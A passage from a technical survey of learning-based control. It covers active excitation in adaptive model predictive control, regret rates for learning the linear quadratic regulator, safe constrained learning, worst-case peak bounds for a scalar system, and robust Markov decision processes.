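Most of the predictive controllers described so far learn passively. They update the set with whatever data their inputs produce, but choose those inputs as if the set would never change. In 1960 and 1961, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum set out the theory of dual control, in which an input both steers the system and reveals how it responds. In principle, dynamic programming gives the best compromise between steering and learning. But it has to account for everything the agent might learn later, and the computation quickly becomes too large, so practical methods use approximations.

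The simplest way to keep data coming in is to add random noise to the input, as the controller of Lei and colleagues does. They show that the squared size of the data along any direction is then at least some c with probability at least p, whatever the current state. The guaranteed bound on the estimation error after T observations shrinks roughly as 1/√(cpT). If weaker noise reduced c to a quarter, the agent would need about four times as many observations for the same accuracy. The noise keeps disturbing the system after the agent has learned enough, which adds to regret. For some goals, such as minimizing the peak of the scalar system, probing brings no benefit in the worst case.

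Lorenzen and colleagues instead made excitation a constraint, so every input must keep the recent data sufficiently varied. Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020) object in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* that this can cause excessive probing, especially once the uncertainty is small. The designer must also choose the required level of excitation, β. Lu and colleagues report that the set shrinks slowly if β is too small, and that the planner often cannot meet the constraint if β is too large.

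Lu and colleagues therefore reward excitation without requiring a fixed amount. Their planner minimizes

predicted control cost − γβ

where β is now the level of excitation that the plan achieves in its least excited direction, and γ is a weight that the designer chooses. Since β depends on the inputs in a way that makes the problem hard to solve exactly, the planner uses a linear approximation around the previous plan. The reward can't make the planning problem infeasible, but it doesn't guarantee that the real data will be exciting, because the controller applies only the first input before it plans again. The stability proof also requires the designer to switch the term off after some finite time.

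### How much an excitation term helps

Lu and colleagues compared four controllers on the system from their 5,000-step simulation, using the same starting point and disturbances for each.

| Controller | Set after 100 steps, percent of initial size | Computing time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenzen's design, no excitation | 18.26 | 0.32 |
| Lorenzen's design, fixed excitation constraint | 18.51 | 0.95 |
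| Lu and colleagues, no excitation term | 18.26 | 0.31 |
| Lu and colleagues, excitation term with γ = 1,000 | 16.56 | 0.34 |

The excitation term made the final set about 9 percent smaller, while the fixed constraint made it slightly larger. If size means volume, as in the paper's plots, the average side of the box ended at about 55 percent of its initial length with the excitation term, instead of about 57 percent without it. The width of a tube depends on these lengths, so it would hardly change.

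The gain is also small compared with the variation between runs. In the 5,000-step simulation, which used the same weight, the set was at 12.75 percent after 100 steps. The starting point and the disturbances therefore made more than twice as much difference as the excitation term. The comparison leaves out the control cost, so it can't show whether the extra excitation was worthwhile.

There is better evidence that the term works in the intended direction. When Lu and colleagues raised γ from 0.001 to 1,000 and changed nothing else, the set after 20 steps was smaller. The reduction was modest, probably because the disturbances and the initial movement toward the target already excited the system. A larger reduction is more likely where a passive controller would barely act.

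### Planning for what an input would reveal

The 2020 controller of Parsi and colleagues estimates how much an input would reduce its uncertainty before applying it. For each candidate input, the controller predicts the next state from its current best parameter estimate, works out which models that measurement would rule out, and builds a second, narrower tube for the models that would remain. It minimizes the worst-case cost over the narrower tube, which favors inputs that would rule out high-cost models. The limits still apply to the full tube for the current set, so a wrong prediction can hurt performance but not safety.

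A test of this used a simulated system with two inputs, where the effect of the second was very uncertain. The passive controller did not excite that input, and its total cost was 6.04. The active controller used it more and reduced the cost to 4.49 with a narrower tube two steps long, and to 4.21 with one five steps long. Average solver time rose from 0.04 seconds to about 1 second.

After ten steps, the two-step version's uncertainty set was about the same size as the passive controller's, but it was narrower for the parameter with more influence on performance. The size of the set is therefore a poor measure of how useful the learning was, which also limits what the percentages in Lu's experiment can show.

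*Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation* (Parsi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) improved the prediction of future sets. An earlier controller assumed that each future set would be the exact intersection of the old set and the new window. The real update keeps only a fixed number of faces, so that controller overestimated how much the set would shrink. The new controller includes the real update in its planning problem and, in the paper's simulations, looks five steps ahead.

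The simulated system had two unknown parameters, each between −1.2 and 1.2, and had to follow five targets over 100 steps. In one run, the passive controller at first did not use its inputs because the uncertainty set was large and it had no incentive to explore. It tracked the target badly until data that arrived without exploration had narrowed the set.

| Controller | Tube | Cost in this run |
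|---|---|---|
| Passive | Flexible | 184.8 |
| Predicts the real update | Flexible | 63.0 |
| Predicts an exact intersection | Fixed shape | 47.3 |
| Predicts the real update | Fixed shape | 43.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the two controllers with flexible tubes, where planned exploration cut the cost by about two thirds. The true parameters in this run were close to a corner of the initial set, so the benefit may be unusually large. But the passive controller also had higher costs than the other three over 500 runs with random parameters and disturbances. All four controllers stayed within the limits in the run shown.

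These controllers explore because they plan as if the next measurement will match their best estimate, whereas a worst-case chooser plans for the least favorable measurement. In the opening example, suppose one try reveals the mean and the agent's estimate is 0.55. It plans for a payoff of 0.2 on the try and 0.55 in every later round, for a total of 0.2 + 0.55(T − 1) over T rounds. This exceeds the safe total of 0.5T once T is at least 8. With an estimate of 0.4, trying never looks worthwhile, and the agent takes the safe option forever even though the true mean is 0.8. Parsi and colleagues report a similar weakness in the controllers that predict the real update, which had high costs in a few runs because the initial estimate was far from the true parameters.

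## How quickly lost performance returns

Probing costs performance now and saves it later. Researchers know the best achievable trade-off most precisely for the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t), with cost x(t)ᵀQ x(t) + u(t)ᵀR u(t) at each step

The designer chooses the matrices Q and R, which set how heavily deviations and inputs count in the total cost. The disturbance is random with mean zero, usually Gaussian, and in the basic problem the states and inputs have no limits. If the agent knows A and B, its best long-run policy is a fixed linear feedback u = −Kx, and it can compute K by solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation. The regret of a learning controller after T steps is its total cost minus T J*, where J* is the best policy's average cost per step.

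Take a scalar system with a = 1.6, b = 1, disturbances of variance 1 and cost x² + u². The feedback u = −kx multiplies the state by 1.6 − k at each step, and its average cost is

(1 + k²) / (1 − (1.6 − k)²).

The best gain is k = 1.19, with a cost of 2.90 per step. A gain of 1.6 cancels the state completely but needs larger inputs, which raises the cost to 3.56 per step. An agent that kept this gain would add 0.66 to its regret at every step.

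### Learning in epochs of doubling length

*Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2018) presented the first efficient algorithm that guarantees, with high probability, that regret grows more slowly than T. The algorithm works in epochs, each twice as long as the one before. During an epoch, the agent applies its current controller and adds random noise to every input. It then fits A and B to the epoch's data by least squares and computes an error radius ε such that the true matrices very probably lie within ε of the estimates. It designs a controller that stabilizes every system within that radius, then starts the next epoch with weaker noise.

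The design step treats the model error as an extra disturbance, at most about ε times as large as the state and input. Suppose the feedback loop amplifies any disturbance by at most a factor h. Through the model error, each disturbance then causes another at most εh times its size. If γ = εh is below 1, the whole series adds up to at most 1/(1 − γ) times the original disturbance. The true system is then stable, and the square root of its cost is at most 1/(1 − γ) times what the estimated model predicts. With ε = 0.05 and h = 4, this factor is 1.25. The algorithm picks the controller with the lowest bound on this cost, so amplification affects its choice less as ε shrinks.

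If the first epoch lasts 100 steps, the agent redesigns its controller only 13 times in the first million steps. The noise variance and the error radius both fall by about 21 percent per epoch. The algorithm discards data from earlier epochs, which simplifies the proof, although Dean and colleagues recommend keeping that data in practice. Its confidence sets are therefore not nested, but they don't need to be, because each controller is stable for its own set and no earlier plan has to remain valid.

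The agent needs a controller that already stabilizes the true system before it starts. It also needs constants that describe how quickly deviations die out under the optimal controller. Dean and colleagues consider the first requirement mild, since an engineer can find such a controller from data collected offline. They also suggest that random inputs could replace the controller during the first epoch, but this is risky if the system is unstable. With a = 1.6 and no feedback, a deviation grows about 12,000-fold in 20 steps.

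### Balancing noise against error

Suppose for simplicity that the noise variance s stays the same for all T steps. The noise costs an amount proportional to s at each step. It also determines how accurate the estimates are, because the error ε shrinks as 1/√(sT). The guarantee for the robust controller allows a loss per step proportional to ε. With all constants set to one, total regret is about

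T s + T/√(sT).

More noise increases the first term and reduces the second. They are equal at s = T^(−1/3), where both are T^(2/3). Making each epoch twice as long as the previous one gives the same rate, because the last epoch contains about half of all the steps.

Dean and colleagues also proved that any algorithm's regret is at least proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ z(t) z(t)ᵀ, which measures how much the algorithm's data excite the least excited direction. The noise in their algorithm therefore adds about T^(2/3) to the regret by itself, so a better proof could not show a lower rate for that algorithm.

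The bound also implies that an agent must let excitation fade if its average regret is to approach zero. If the data stay persistently exciting at a level c, the smallest eigenvalue grows at least as fast as c²T, so regret also grows at least that fast, up to a constant.

### Losing only the square of the error

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) showed that ignoring the model error can give a better rate. Once ε is small enough, the certainty-equivalent controller's loss per step is proportional to ε² instead of ε.

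The reason is that cost changes very little near the best gain. If the agent in the example estimates a as 1.7, it uses a gain of 1.295 and pays 0.048 per step more than necessary. With an estimate of 1.65 it pays 0.012 more, so half the error causes a quarter of the loss. Regret is now about

T s + T/(sT) = T s + 1/s,

and the two terms are equal at s = 1/√T, where both are √T. The table compares the two balances for T = 1,000,000, again with constants set to one.

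| | Robust guarantee | Certainty equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Parameter error | 0.01 | 0.032 |
| Loss per step due to the error | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total loss due to the error | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Total cost of the noise | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The certainty-equivalent agent ends up with three times the parameter error but a tenth of the regret. It also recovers faster, needing four times as many steps to halve its average loss per step, compared with eight times as many under the robust guarantee.

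This comparison is between upper bounds, and a robust controller can do better than its bound. Suppose the agent knows b, knows that a is within 0.1 of 1.6, and minimizes the worst-case average cost. It prepares for a = 1.7 and uses a gain of 1.295, so if a is 1.6, it loses the same 0.048 per step as before. If it knows a to within 0.05, it loses 0.012, a quarter as much, so its loss is also proportional to the square of the error. Dean's algorithm has a rate of T^(2/3) because the amount of noise it uses balances a guarantee that is only linear in ε.

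The constants can matter more than the rates. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) bounds the loss of certainty equivalence by 142 ‖P‖⁸ times the squared error, where P is the solution of the Riccati equation. In the scalar example P is 2.90, so the bound is about 720,000 times the squared error. The actual loss from an error in *a* is about 5 times its square. The theorems are good evidence for how regret grows but provide almost no information about its size.

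### Why the square root is usually the limit

Simchowitz and Foster proved that regret cannot, in general, grow as slowly as the logarithm of T, which is the rate in many simpler learning problems. Some researchers had conjectured that it could because the cost is quadratic. It cannot because an agent using the best feedback is unable to learn some of what it needs to know.

The feedback u = −1.19x multiplies the state in the example by a − 1.19b = 0.41 at each step. A system with a = 2.195 and b = 1.5 has the same multiplier, so the two systems produce identical data under this feedback. But the best gain for the second system is 1.27, and an agent that stayed at 1.19 there would lose 0.05 per step indefinitely without detecting it. To tell the systems apart, the agent has to depart from the feedback, which lowers performance if the first system is the true one. If its squared departures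 add up to D, it can detect parameter differences down to about 1/√D. Smaller differences can go undetected and lead to a loss of up to about T/D over a run of T steps. The sum D + T/D is at least 2√T, so no schedule of probing can keep the loss from growing at least as fast as √T.

Simchowitz and Foster also showed that certainty equivalence with added noise reaches this limit if the agent keeps updating its estimates. For n states and k inputs, regret is of order √(k²nT), compared with √((n + k)³T) in the earlier bound by Mania and colleagues. For a quadrotor with 12 states and 4 inputs, these are about 14√T and 64√T. The new result also covers every system that some linear feedback can stabilize, whereas Mania and colleagues required inputs that can steer the state anywhere.

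Regret can grow more slowly if the agent knows more at the start. If it knows that b = 1, ordinary operation reveals a − 1.19 and therefore a, so it doesn't need to probe. Its squared error in a after t steps is about 0.83/t, and an error in a adds about 5 times its square to the loss at each step. The total loss after T steps is therefore a little over 4 times the natural logarithm of T, or roughly 60 after a million steps. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, found the general condition for this slower growth, which is that any change to the model that would be invisible under the optimal feedback also leaves the optimal gain unchanged, to first order.

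Liu assumes that the agent knows a nominal model and that the true model lies within a distance proportional to T^(−1/4) of it. The best guaranteed regret is of order log T if the condition holds and of order √T if it fails. Regret stays bounded if the unknown parameters have no first-order effect on the optimal gain. So an agent can leave its uncertainty set wide in directions where the remaining models have the same optimal controller.

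### What robustness buys

These rates all assume the agent's estimates are already good. Mania and colleagues stress that guaranteeing stability requires a much smaller error for certainty equivalence than for Dean's robust controller. The scalar example shows what can happen before the estimates are good. Suppose the agent knows that b = 1 and that a lies in a range around 1.6. The certainty-equivalent gain is 1.19 whatever the range, while the robust gain minimizes the worst-case average cost.

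| Range of a | Certainty equivalence, worst cost | Robust gain, worst cost | Robust gain, cost if a = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.2 | unlimited | 5.56 | 3.56 |
| 1.5 to 1.7 | 3.27 | 3.20 | 2.95 |
| 1.59 to 1.61 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.90 |

In the first row, if a is 2.2, certainty equivalence multiplies the state by 1.01 at every step, so deviations grow without limit. The robust gain of 1.6 prevents this, but its cost is 23 percent above the optimum if a is 1.6. In the last row, the robust controller adds almost no cost but also provides almost no protection. Robustness is therefore most valuable at the start, when the set is wide. Regret can understate this benefit because it can hide a dangerous early peak that Ho's measure would capture.

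Dean and colleagues compared their robust algorithm with three others in simulation. An optimistic method picks the model in the confidence set with the lowest achievable cost and applies the optimal controller for it. Thompson sampling draws a model from the set at random and applies the optimal controller for that one. Theרthird and simplest method was certainty equivalence, with the same noise schedule as the robust algorithm. The test system had three weakly connected states and was slightly unstable. Each run started with data from 100 steps under a stabilizing controller, which did not count toward regret.

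Over 500 runs, all the methods had very similar regret, both at the median and at the 90th percentile. The best optimistic methods have a √T regret guarantee, but their expected advantage did not appear over this horizon. The robust algorithm's controllers did best when Dean and colleagues measured how well each epoch's controller would perform if the agent stopped learning and kept it forever. An engineer who might have to freeze the controller early would therefore have a reason to prefer the robust algorithm.

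Dean and colleagues point out that the test system's near-instability and low penalty on inputs suit robust methods and may hurt optimistic ones, though they found similar results on a second unstable system. They also gave every method the actual estimation errors instead of computed bounds, and report that this made little difference. They approximated the optimistic method because the exact version requires solving an optimization problem with no known efficient solution. Even so, optimism and Thompson sampling estimated the parameters about as well as the robust algorithm, without adding any noise. Dean and colleagues suspect that switching controllers between epochs excites the system more than the theory accounts for.

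### Regret when the state has limits

Hard limits are another reason to keep an uncertainty set, because an agent can have a small average loss and still break a limit. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) proposed an algorithm that learns during a single run while respecting limits on states and inputs. The algorithm's regret is of order T^(2/3), measured against the best linear feedback that is safe for every possible disturbance.

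That benchmark can be very weak. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) studies systems with one state and one input, and requires the expected next state, a x + b u, to stay between two limits. If the disturbance is bounded, this is equivalent to a hard limit on the state. If it is Gaussian, x can take any value, so the only linear feedback that is always safe is the one that cancels the state completely. In the example, that feedback has a gain of 1.6 and a cost of 3.56, and it remains the only safe choice even if the limits are so wide that a gain of 1.19 would almost never reach them. An agent could therefore have zero regret against this benchmark and still incur 0.66 more cost per step than with the gain of 1.19.

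A truncated linear controller is a better benchmark. It applies −Kx unless that would take the expected next state past a limit. In that case, it picks the input that puts the expected state exactly on the limit. Schiffer and Janson (2025) prove a regret bound of order √T against the best controller of this kind in the second part of *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general, because the problem reduces to the ordinary unconstrained one when the limits are very wide.

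Their algorithm first explores for about √T steps with a controller the designer already knows is safe, which gives estimates accurate to about T^(−1/4). It then chooses between two modes. If disturbances are small relative to the limits, the agent uses the ordinary certainty-equivalent gain and corrects any input that might be unsafe under a model still in the set. It makes these corrections on at most about a T^(−1/4) fraction of the T steps, and each reduces performance by about T^(−1/4), for a total loss of about √T.

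If disturbances are large, the state repeatedly reaches the limits, which helps the agent learn. Suppose the limits are −1 and 1. At x = 1 the feedback applies −1.19. At x = 4 it would apply −4.76, but the expected next state would then be 1.64, which is above the limit, so the truncated controller applies −5.4. The input is no longer a fixed multiple of the state, so the agent can distinguish a from b without added noise. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration".

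The agent still loses some performance because it adjusts its inputs to be safe for every model in the current set. As in the robust guarantee, the loss at each step is at most proportional to the error. But the error now falls as 1/√t without added noise, which would itself reduce performance, so the total loss over T steps is about √T. In this case, enforcing safety also produces information that offsets part of the performance loss it causes.

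These results require a known box that contains a and b, a known noise distribution and the initial safe controller. The safety guarantee holds with probability approaching 1 as T grows. Schiffer and Janson proved it only for one state and one input, and it is unclear whether their method extends to larger systems.

*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) achieves √T for any number of states and inputs, but with weaker limits. The disturbances are Gaussian, and each limit has to hold at each step only with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the system could break a limit at 50,000 of a million steps and still satisfy the requirement. The earlier results for larger systems gave T^(2/3) for limits that must hold under every allowed disturbance. The paper also assumes that doing nothing is stable and safe with some margin, or that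 the designer knows a linear feedback with those properties. It leaves open whether certainty equivalence achieves √T under such limits.

### Regret with set-membership sets

These algorithms all rely on least squares. Set membership can learn faster when noise is bounded, and *Set Membership Estimation for Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Xu and Li, 2026) shows that this can also reduce regret. The agent repeatedly chooses among options with known features and receives a reward linear in those features, plus bounded noise. It picks the option with the highest possible reward across the parameter vectors still in its set. If the noise bound is tight and the noise comes close to it often enough, regret after T rounds is of order d³ log T for d unknown parameters. Standard guarantees with confidence sets are of order d√T, or grow as log² T if the best option always leads by a fixed margin.

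The bound's logarithmic growth helps only over long runs. With two unknowns, uniform noise between −1 and 1, and the limits on parameters and features also set to 1, Xu and Li's bound is about 145,000 after a million rounds. Another million rounds would add less than 6,000 to it. They don't require persistent excitation, because a direction that no option's features ever point in has no effect on rewards, so the uncertainty set can stay wide there.

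Choosing among options is simpler than control, because the agent's choices do not affect which options it faces later. But a rough calculation suggests that a controller could benefit too. Li and colleagues showed that the set's width can fall as 1/T under noise such as uniform noise. If the agent probes with variance s, the width in the direction that only probing reveals should be about 1/(T√s). With certainty equivalence, total regret would then be about

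T s + 1/(T s),

which stays constant if s = 1/T. This does not contradict the √T limits. Simchowitz and Foster assume Gaussian noise, and Liu's lower bounds exclude noise whose density drops abruptly at its limits, as that of uniform noise does.

This is a scaling argument, not a theorem, and it omits constants and logarithms. It also needs a tight noise bound even more than ordinary set-membership estimation does. If the bound is too large, the uncertainty set keeps some residual width, which grows as the agent's probing weakens.

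## Uncertainty too large for one fixed controller

Dean's algorithm starts from a controller that stabilizes the true system. Most of the predictive controllers described earlier have a stronger requirement: a single linear feedback that stabilizes every model in the initial set. Lu and colleagues, for example, assume that an engineer can find such a feedback offline, along with a region of states that it contracts whichever model is true. The tube and the terminal set both depend on this feedback because, even before any data arrive, the planner needs a safe way to end its plan. Dey and Bhasin attribute the requirement to using one planning problem for all the models.

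In the scalar system x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t), suppose a lies between −Δ and Δ and the disturbances are at most 1. A single feedback gain can stabilize the system only for values of a within an interval shorter than 2, so no fixed gain works for every possible a once Δ reaches 1.

*Adaptive Tube MPC* recomputes the feedback as the estimate improves, but this does not remove the limit in this system. The method treats the estimation error as an extra disturbance and assumes a terminal set that can withstand the whole initial uncertainty. If the state may range over ±X, the error in *a* can contribute at least ΔX to the next state. For Δ of 1 or more, that already fills the permitted range, so no such terminal set exists. Safe control is still possible, since Ho's midpoint rule keeps the state bounded for any Δ as long as the inputs have no limits.

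### Choosing one model and acting on it

Ho, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, drop the requirement that one controller cover the whole uncertainty set. At each step, their algorithm records the latest transition and selects one model that could have produced all the data so far. It then applies a controller that a robust design method supplies for that model. This controller only has to tolerate model errors up to some small ρ. The first controller does not have to stabilize the true system.

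Ho and colleagues count mistakes, meaning steps at which the system fails a stated requirement, such as keeping |x| below 1. Suppose the controller makes at most M mistakes as long as the selected model stays within ρ of the true one. The total number of mistakes, over all time, is then at most

M (2γD/ρ + 1),

where D is the diameter of the initial uncertainty set and γ measures how economically the selector moves.

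The argument divides time into stretches during which the selected model moves by no more than ρ in total. The model selected at the end of a stretch fits all the data, so it could have generated them, and every controller used during the stretch was designed for a model within ρ of it. The guarantee for small errors therefore applies, and the stretch contains at most M mistakes, even if the selected model is far from the true one. A new stretch begins only after the selected model has moved by about ρ, and its total movement over all stretches is at most γD. With D = 6, ρ = 0.5, γ = 1 and M = 4, the system makes at most 100 mistakes, even if the agent never finds the true model.

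### Moving as little as the data allow

A selector that kept jumping between distant models would ruin this bound, even if every model fitted the data. Computer scientists call the problem of limiting this movement nested convex body chasing. A player sees a sequence of convex sets, each inside the previous one, and has to pick a point in each set before seeing the next, while keeping the total distance traveled small. The ratio γ compares this distance with the farthest that a player who knew the last set in advance might have to move. Set-membership estimation produces such a sequence when the unknown parameters enter the model linearly.

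A simple strategy keeps the current point until new data exclude it, then moves to the nearest point of the new set. For n unknown parameters, its guaranteed ratio is (n − 1)n^((n+1)/2). A better strategy picks the Steiner point, which is the average of the set's farthest points over all directions. Its ratio is n/2. With five parameters, the two guarantees are 500 and 2.5. The Steiner point lies well inside the set, so it is harder for the next observation to exclude than the nearest point, which lies on the edge.

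The Steiner point of an interval is its midpoint. When the interval shrinks, the midpoint moves by at most half the length lost, so in the scalar system it moves by at most Δ in total, however long the system runs. If the sets of consistent models are not convex, Ho and colleagues still prove that the number of mistakes is finite, but their bound can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

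The design was tested on a simulated cart that had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it, without leaving its track or exceeding an acceleration limit. The measurements were noisy, and the masses, length and friction varied across 900 settings. After 12 seconds the pole was up in 80 percent of the settings, compared with 99 percent for a controller given the true parameters. After 50 seconds both had succeeded in every setting.

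The general guarantees are much looser than this performance suggests. Ho and colleagues also bound the size of the state, but the bound grows exponentially with the diameter of the initial set. For the scalar system with Δ = 3, starting at rest, the bound is about 638.

### The exact price of one unknown number

The correct figure is 4, which follows from Ho's result that the best guaranteed peak is 1 + Δ. The midpoint rule attains this peak and has the same kind of design, with the midpoint as the selector and a controller that cancels the predicted state.

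The two-step argument given earlier shows why no policy does better. The harder half of the proof shows that the midpoint rule never does worse, even if the disturbances are chosen to be mild at first and preserve uncertainty for later. Let L be the length of the surviving interval. The midpoint is wrong by at most L/2, so the next state is at most L|x|/2 + 1. Ho shows that after each step, the new value of L|x| is at most the old L. The product L|x| starts at no more than 2Δ and L never increases, so no state exceeds Δ + 1.

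This is because a large jump requires an extreme value of a, which rules out most other values. If Δ = 3, for example, the first disturbance might move the state from 0 to 1. The midpoint of [−3, 3] is 0, so the agent applies no input, and the second state can be anything up to 4.

| Second state | Surviving values of a | Largest possible third state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
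| 3 | 2 to 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | exactly 3 | 1 |

The last row is the worst case described earlier. A smaller second state leaves more uncertainty, but the third state still can't exceed 3.

How much not knowing a raises the guaranteed peak depends on the width of the interval, not on how unstable the system is. If a lies between 9 and 11, an uncontrolled deviation grows about tenfold per step, yet the guaranteed peak is only 2, because the agent can cancel the part of a it knows. This again requires unlimited inputs. The guaranteed peak also depends on where the system starts. From a state of 2 with Δ = 3, the best guaranteed peak is 7.

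This result requires keeping the whole interval. An earlier controller by Ho and John Doyle keeps only the window from the largest past state. With Δ = 3 and a natural choice of starting value, its worst case can get close to 13. That controller solves a harder problem, since it assumes no bound on a or on the disturbance. Only part of the difference therefore comes from discarding data.

### What probing, committing and optimism cost

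The midpoint rule never experiments. Ho proves that for this objective, the usual ways of seeking information make the worst case worse.

| Rule, with Δ = 3 | Worst-case peak |
|---|---|
| Midpoint | 4 |
| Midpoint, plus a test input of 0.5 at the start | 5.5 |
| Identify a, then freeze the feedback | at least 7 |
| Use the surviving value closest to 0 | at least 5 |
| Use an endpoint of the surviving interval | at least 11 |

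A test input can push the state too far before the agent learns anything from it. If the state is zero, an input of 0.5 plus a disturbance of 1 moves it to 1.5. The agent learns nothing about a from this step because the state started at zero. If a is 3, the next state can be 5.5.

Committing early to a fixed feedback also fails. If the agent's test inputs at rest never exceed 1, the disturbance can cancel each of them, so the state stays at zero and the agent learns nothing. The feedback it eventually fixes is then wrong by at least 3 for some possible a, and the state can grow without limit. Larger test inputs can't be fully cancelled, but an input above 1 plus a disturbance of 1 moves the state past 2, and the next step can take it past 7.

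An optimistic agent acts on the surviving model with the lowest achievable cost. Here that rule cannot rank the models, because an agent that knew a could hold the peak to 1 whatever the value of a. If the cost also counts the size of the inputs, the optimist prefers the value of a closest to zero. Suppose the state goes from 1 to 2, as in the second row of the earlier table, so a is between 1 and 3. The optimist assumes a = 1 and applies −2. If a is 3, the next state can be 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. The midpoint rule would apply −4, and the next state would be at most 3. Drawing a at random from the surviving interval can match the midpoint on average, but some draws lead to a peak above 4.

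A passive controller can work because disturbances supply the information. They can do harm through an unknown *a* only by moving the state away from zero, and the larger the state, the more the next observation reveals about *a*.

That does not carry over to every worst-case problem, and Ho limits the claim to the peak. Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, studies an agent that does not know the sign of its inputs' effect, and finds that the optimal worst-case policy balances exploration against immediate control. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, extends this to a wider range of unknown input effects. The optimal policy there adds a random term while data are insufficient and later becomes ordinary certainty equivalence. Both results use a cost that accumulates over time, so an early test can reduce later costs by more than it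 adds. The unknown also differs, because an agent can learn how the state evolves by watching it but has to use an input to learn what that input does.

### Why regret does not measure the peak

Regret also allows good performance later to offset poor performance earlier, but a limit on the peak does not. The midpoint rule's regret can grow in proportion to T, as in the earlier example where the state stays at 0.25.

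Ho shows that the opposite failure can occur under the same cost, |x|. The example adds test inputs to the midpoint rule at times that double, such as steps 100, 200 and 400, and their size grows as the square root of the time. Regret then grows only as √T, as it does for the best linear quadratic regulator algorithms, but the peak is unbounded. Choosing between the two rules by regret would therefore favor the one with no safety guarantee.

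The ranking reverses on the same trajectories if the cost instead counts the steps on which |x| exceeds a level slightly above 1. The midpoint rule then has bounded regret, while the probing rule's regret increases every few tests. A finite number of mistakes is a stronger guarantee than a vanishing average, but it does not limit how bad each mistake is, so Ho and colleagues prove a separate bound on the state.

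### Several dimensions, unknown functions and changing parameters

Ho proves the exact value only for a system with one state variable and one unknown number. For a system with n state variables and an unknown matrix whose entries lie between −Δ and Δ, he conjectures that the worst case can produce roughly one jump per direction, so that the peak grows as Δⁿ. With Δ = 3 and four state variables, the peak would be 81 times some constant. The midpoint has several natural generalizations in higher dimensions, including the Steiner point and the center of the smallest enclosing ball, and nobody knows which is optimal.

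Even one unknown constant can make a strongly nonlinear system impossible to stabilize reliably. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* describes a system with Gaussian noise in which the unknown constant multiplies a known function of the state. If that function grows as the fourth power of the state or faster, the state has a positive probability of growing without bound under every feedback law. Noise always leaves a small error in the estimate of the constant, and the nonlinearity amplifies that error faster than new data can reduce it.

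Feedback can handle much less uncertainty when the whole function is unknown. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t), where the agent knows only a bound on how steeply f can change over large distances. Some feedback law stabilizes every such system if that bound is below 3/2 + √2 (about 2.91), and no law does if it is at or above that threshold. An agent that knows f is a straight line through zero can cope with any slope, because one observation gives it information about f at every state. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, finds that the threshold falls toward 1 as the number of state variables grows, and is below 1.15 for 100 of them. Below a slope of 1, the system stays bounded without any control, so in high dimensions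 learning adds very little unless the agent knows something about the form of f.

The uncertainty's constancy matters as much as its form. If a can change freely at each step, the guaranteed peak is finite only for Δ below 1, so learning cannot stabilize a wider range of uncertainty than a fixed feedback can.

Guo gives a case in between, where a switches at random between two values and the agent cannot observe the switches directly. If a switches with probability p at each step, some feedback law keeps the mean squared state bounded exactly when

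(distance between the values)² × p(1 − p) < 1.

For the values −3 and 3, p must be below about 0.029 (one switch every 35 steps on average) or above about 0.971. The high range works because a parameter that switches at nearly every step is predictable too. The hardest case is p = 0.5, where past values don't help predict the next one. The two values must then be less than 2 apart, the same limit (Δ below 1) as for a parameter that varies freely.

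## Reinforcement learning that moves between pessimism and optimism

Optimism only worsened the worst-case peak of the scalar system. But reinforcement learning usually scores an agent by its total reward, and in that setting optimism is a standard way to get the agent to explore. An agent can use the same uncertainty set pessimistically or optimistically, and several algorithms move from one to the other as data arrive.

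### One set, two ways to plan

These algorithms describe the environment as a Markov decision process. An agent that takes action a in state s receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′). The value V(s) is the total reward it can expect from s onward. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the probabilities for each state-action pair lie in a set U(s, a). A pessimist works backward from the last step with

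V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

An optimist replaces the min with a max. Both calculations are easy because each pair has its own worst or best case, but this separation also makes the pessimist more conservative. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019) compare the pessimist to a chess player who prepares for the worst opponent in every position, even if no single opponent could play that way in one game.

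In the earlier choice between a safe payoff of 0.5 and an option with a mean between 0.2 and 0.9, the pessimist never tries the uncertain option. The optimist values it at 0.9 and tries it. If the true mean is 0.3, the optimist lowers its valuation below 0.5 as results come in and stops choosing the option. An optimist that overestimates an option therefore collects the data that correct its estimate. With enough data on the option, both agents would value it at about 0.3 and choose the safe payoff.

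The usual set contains every distribution whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most a radius ψ. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, give the standard formula for n visits, S states and A actions:

ψ = √( (2/n) log(SA 2^S / δ) )

With 10 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.52 after 100 visits and 0.05 after 10,000. Two distributions can't differ by more than 2, so the set excludes nothing during the first six visits.

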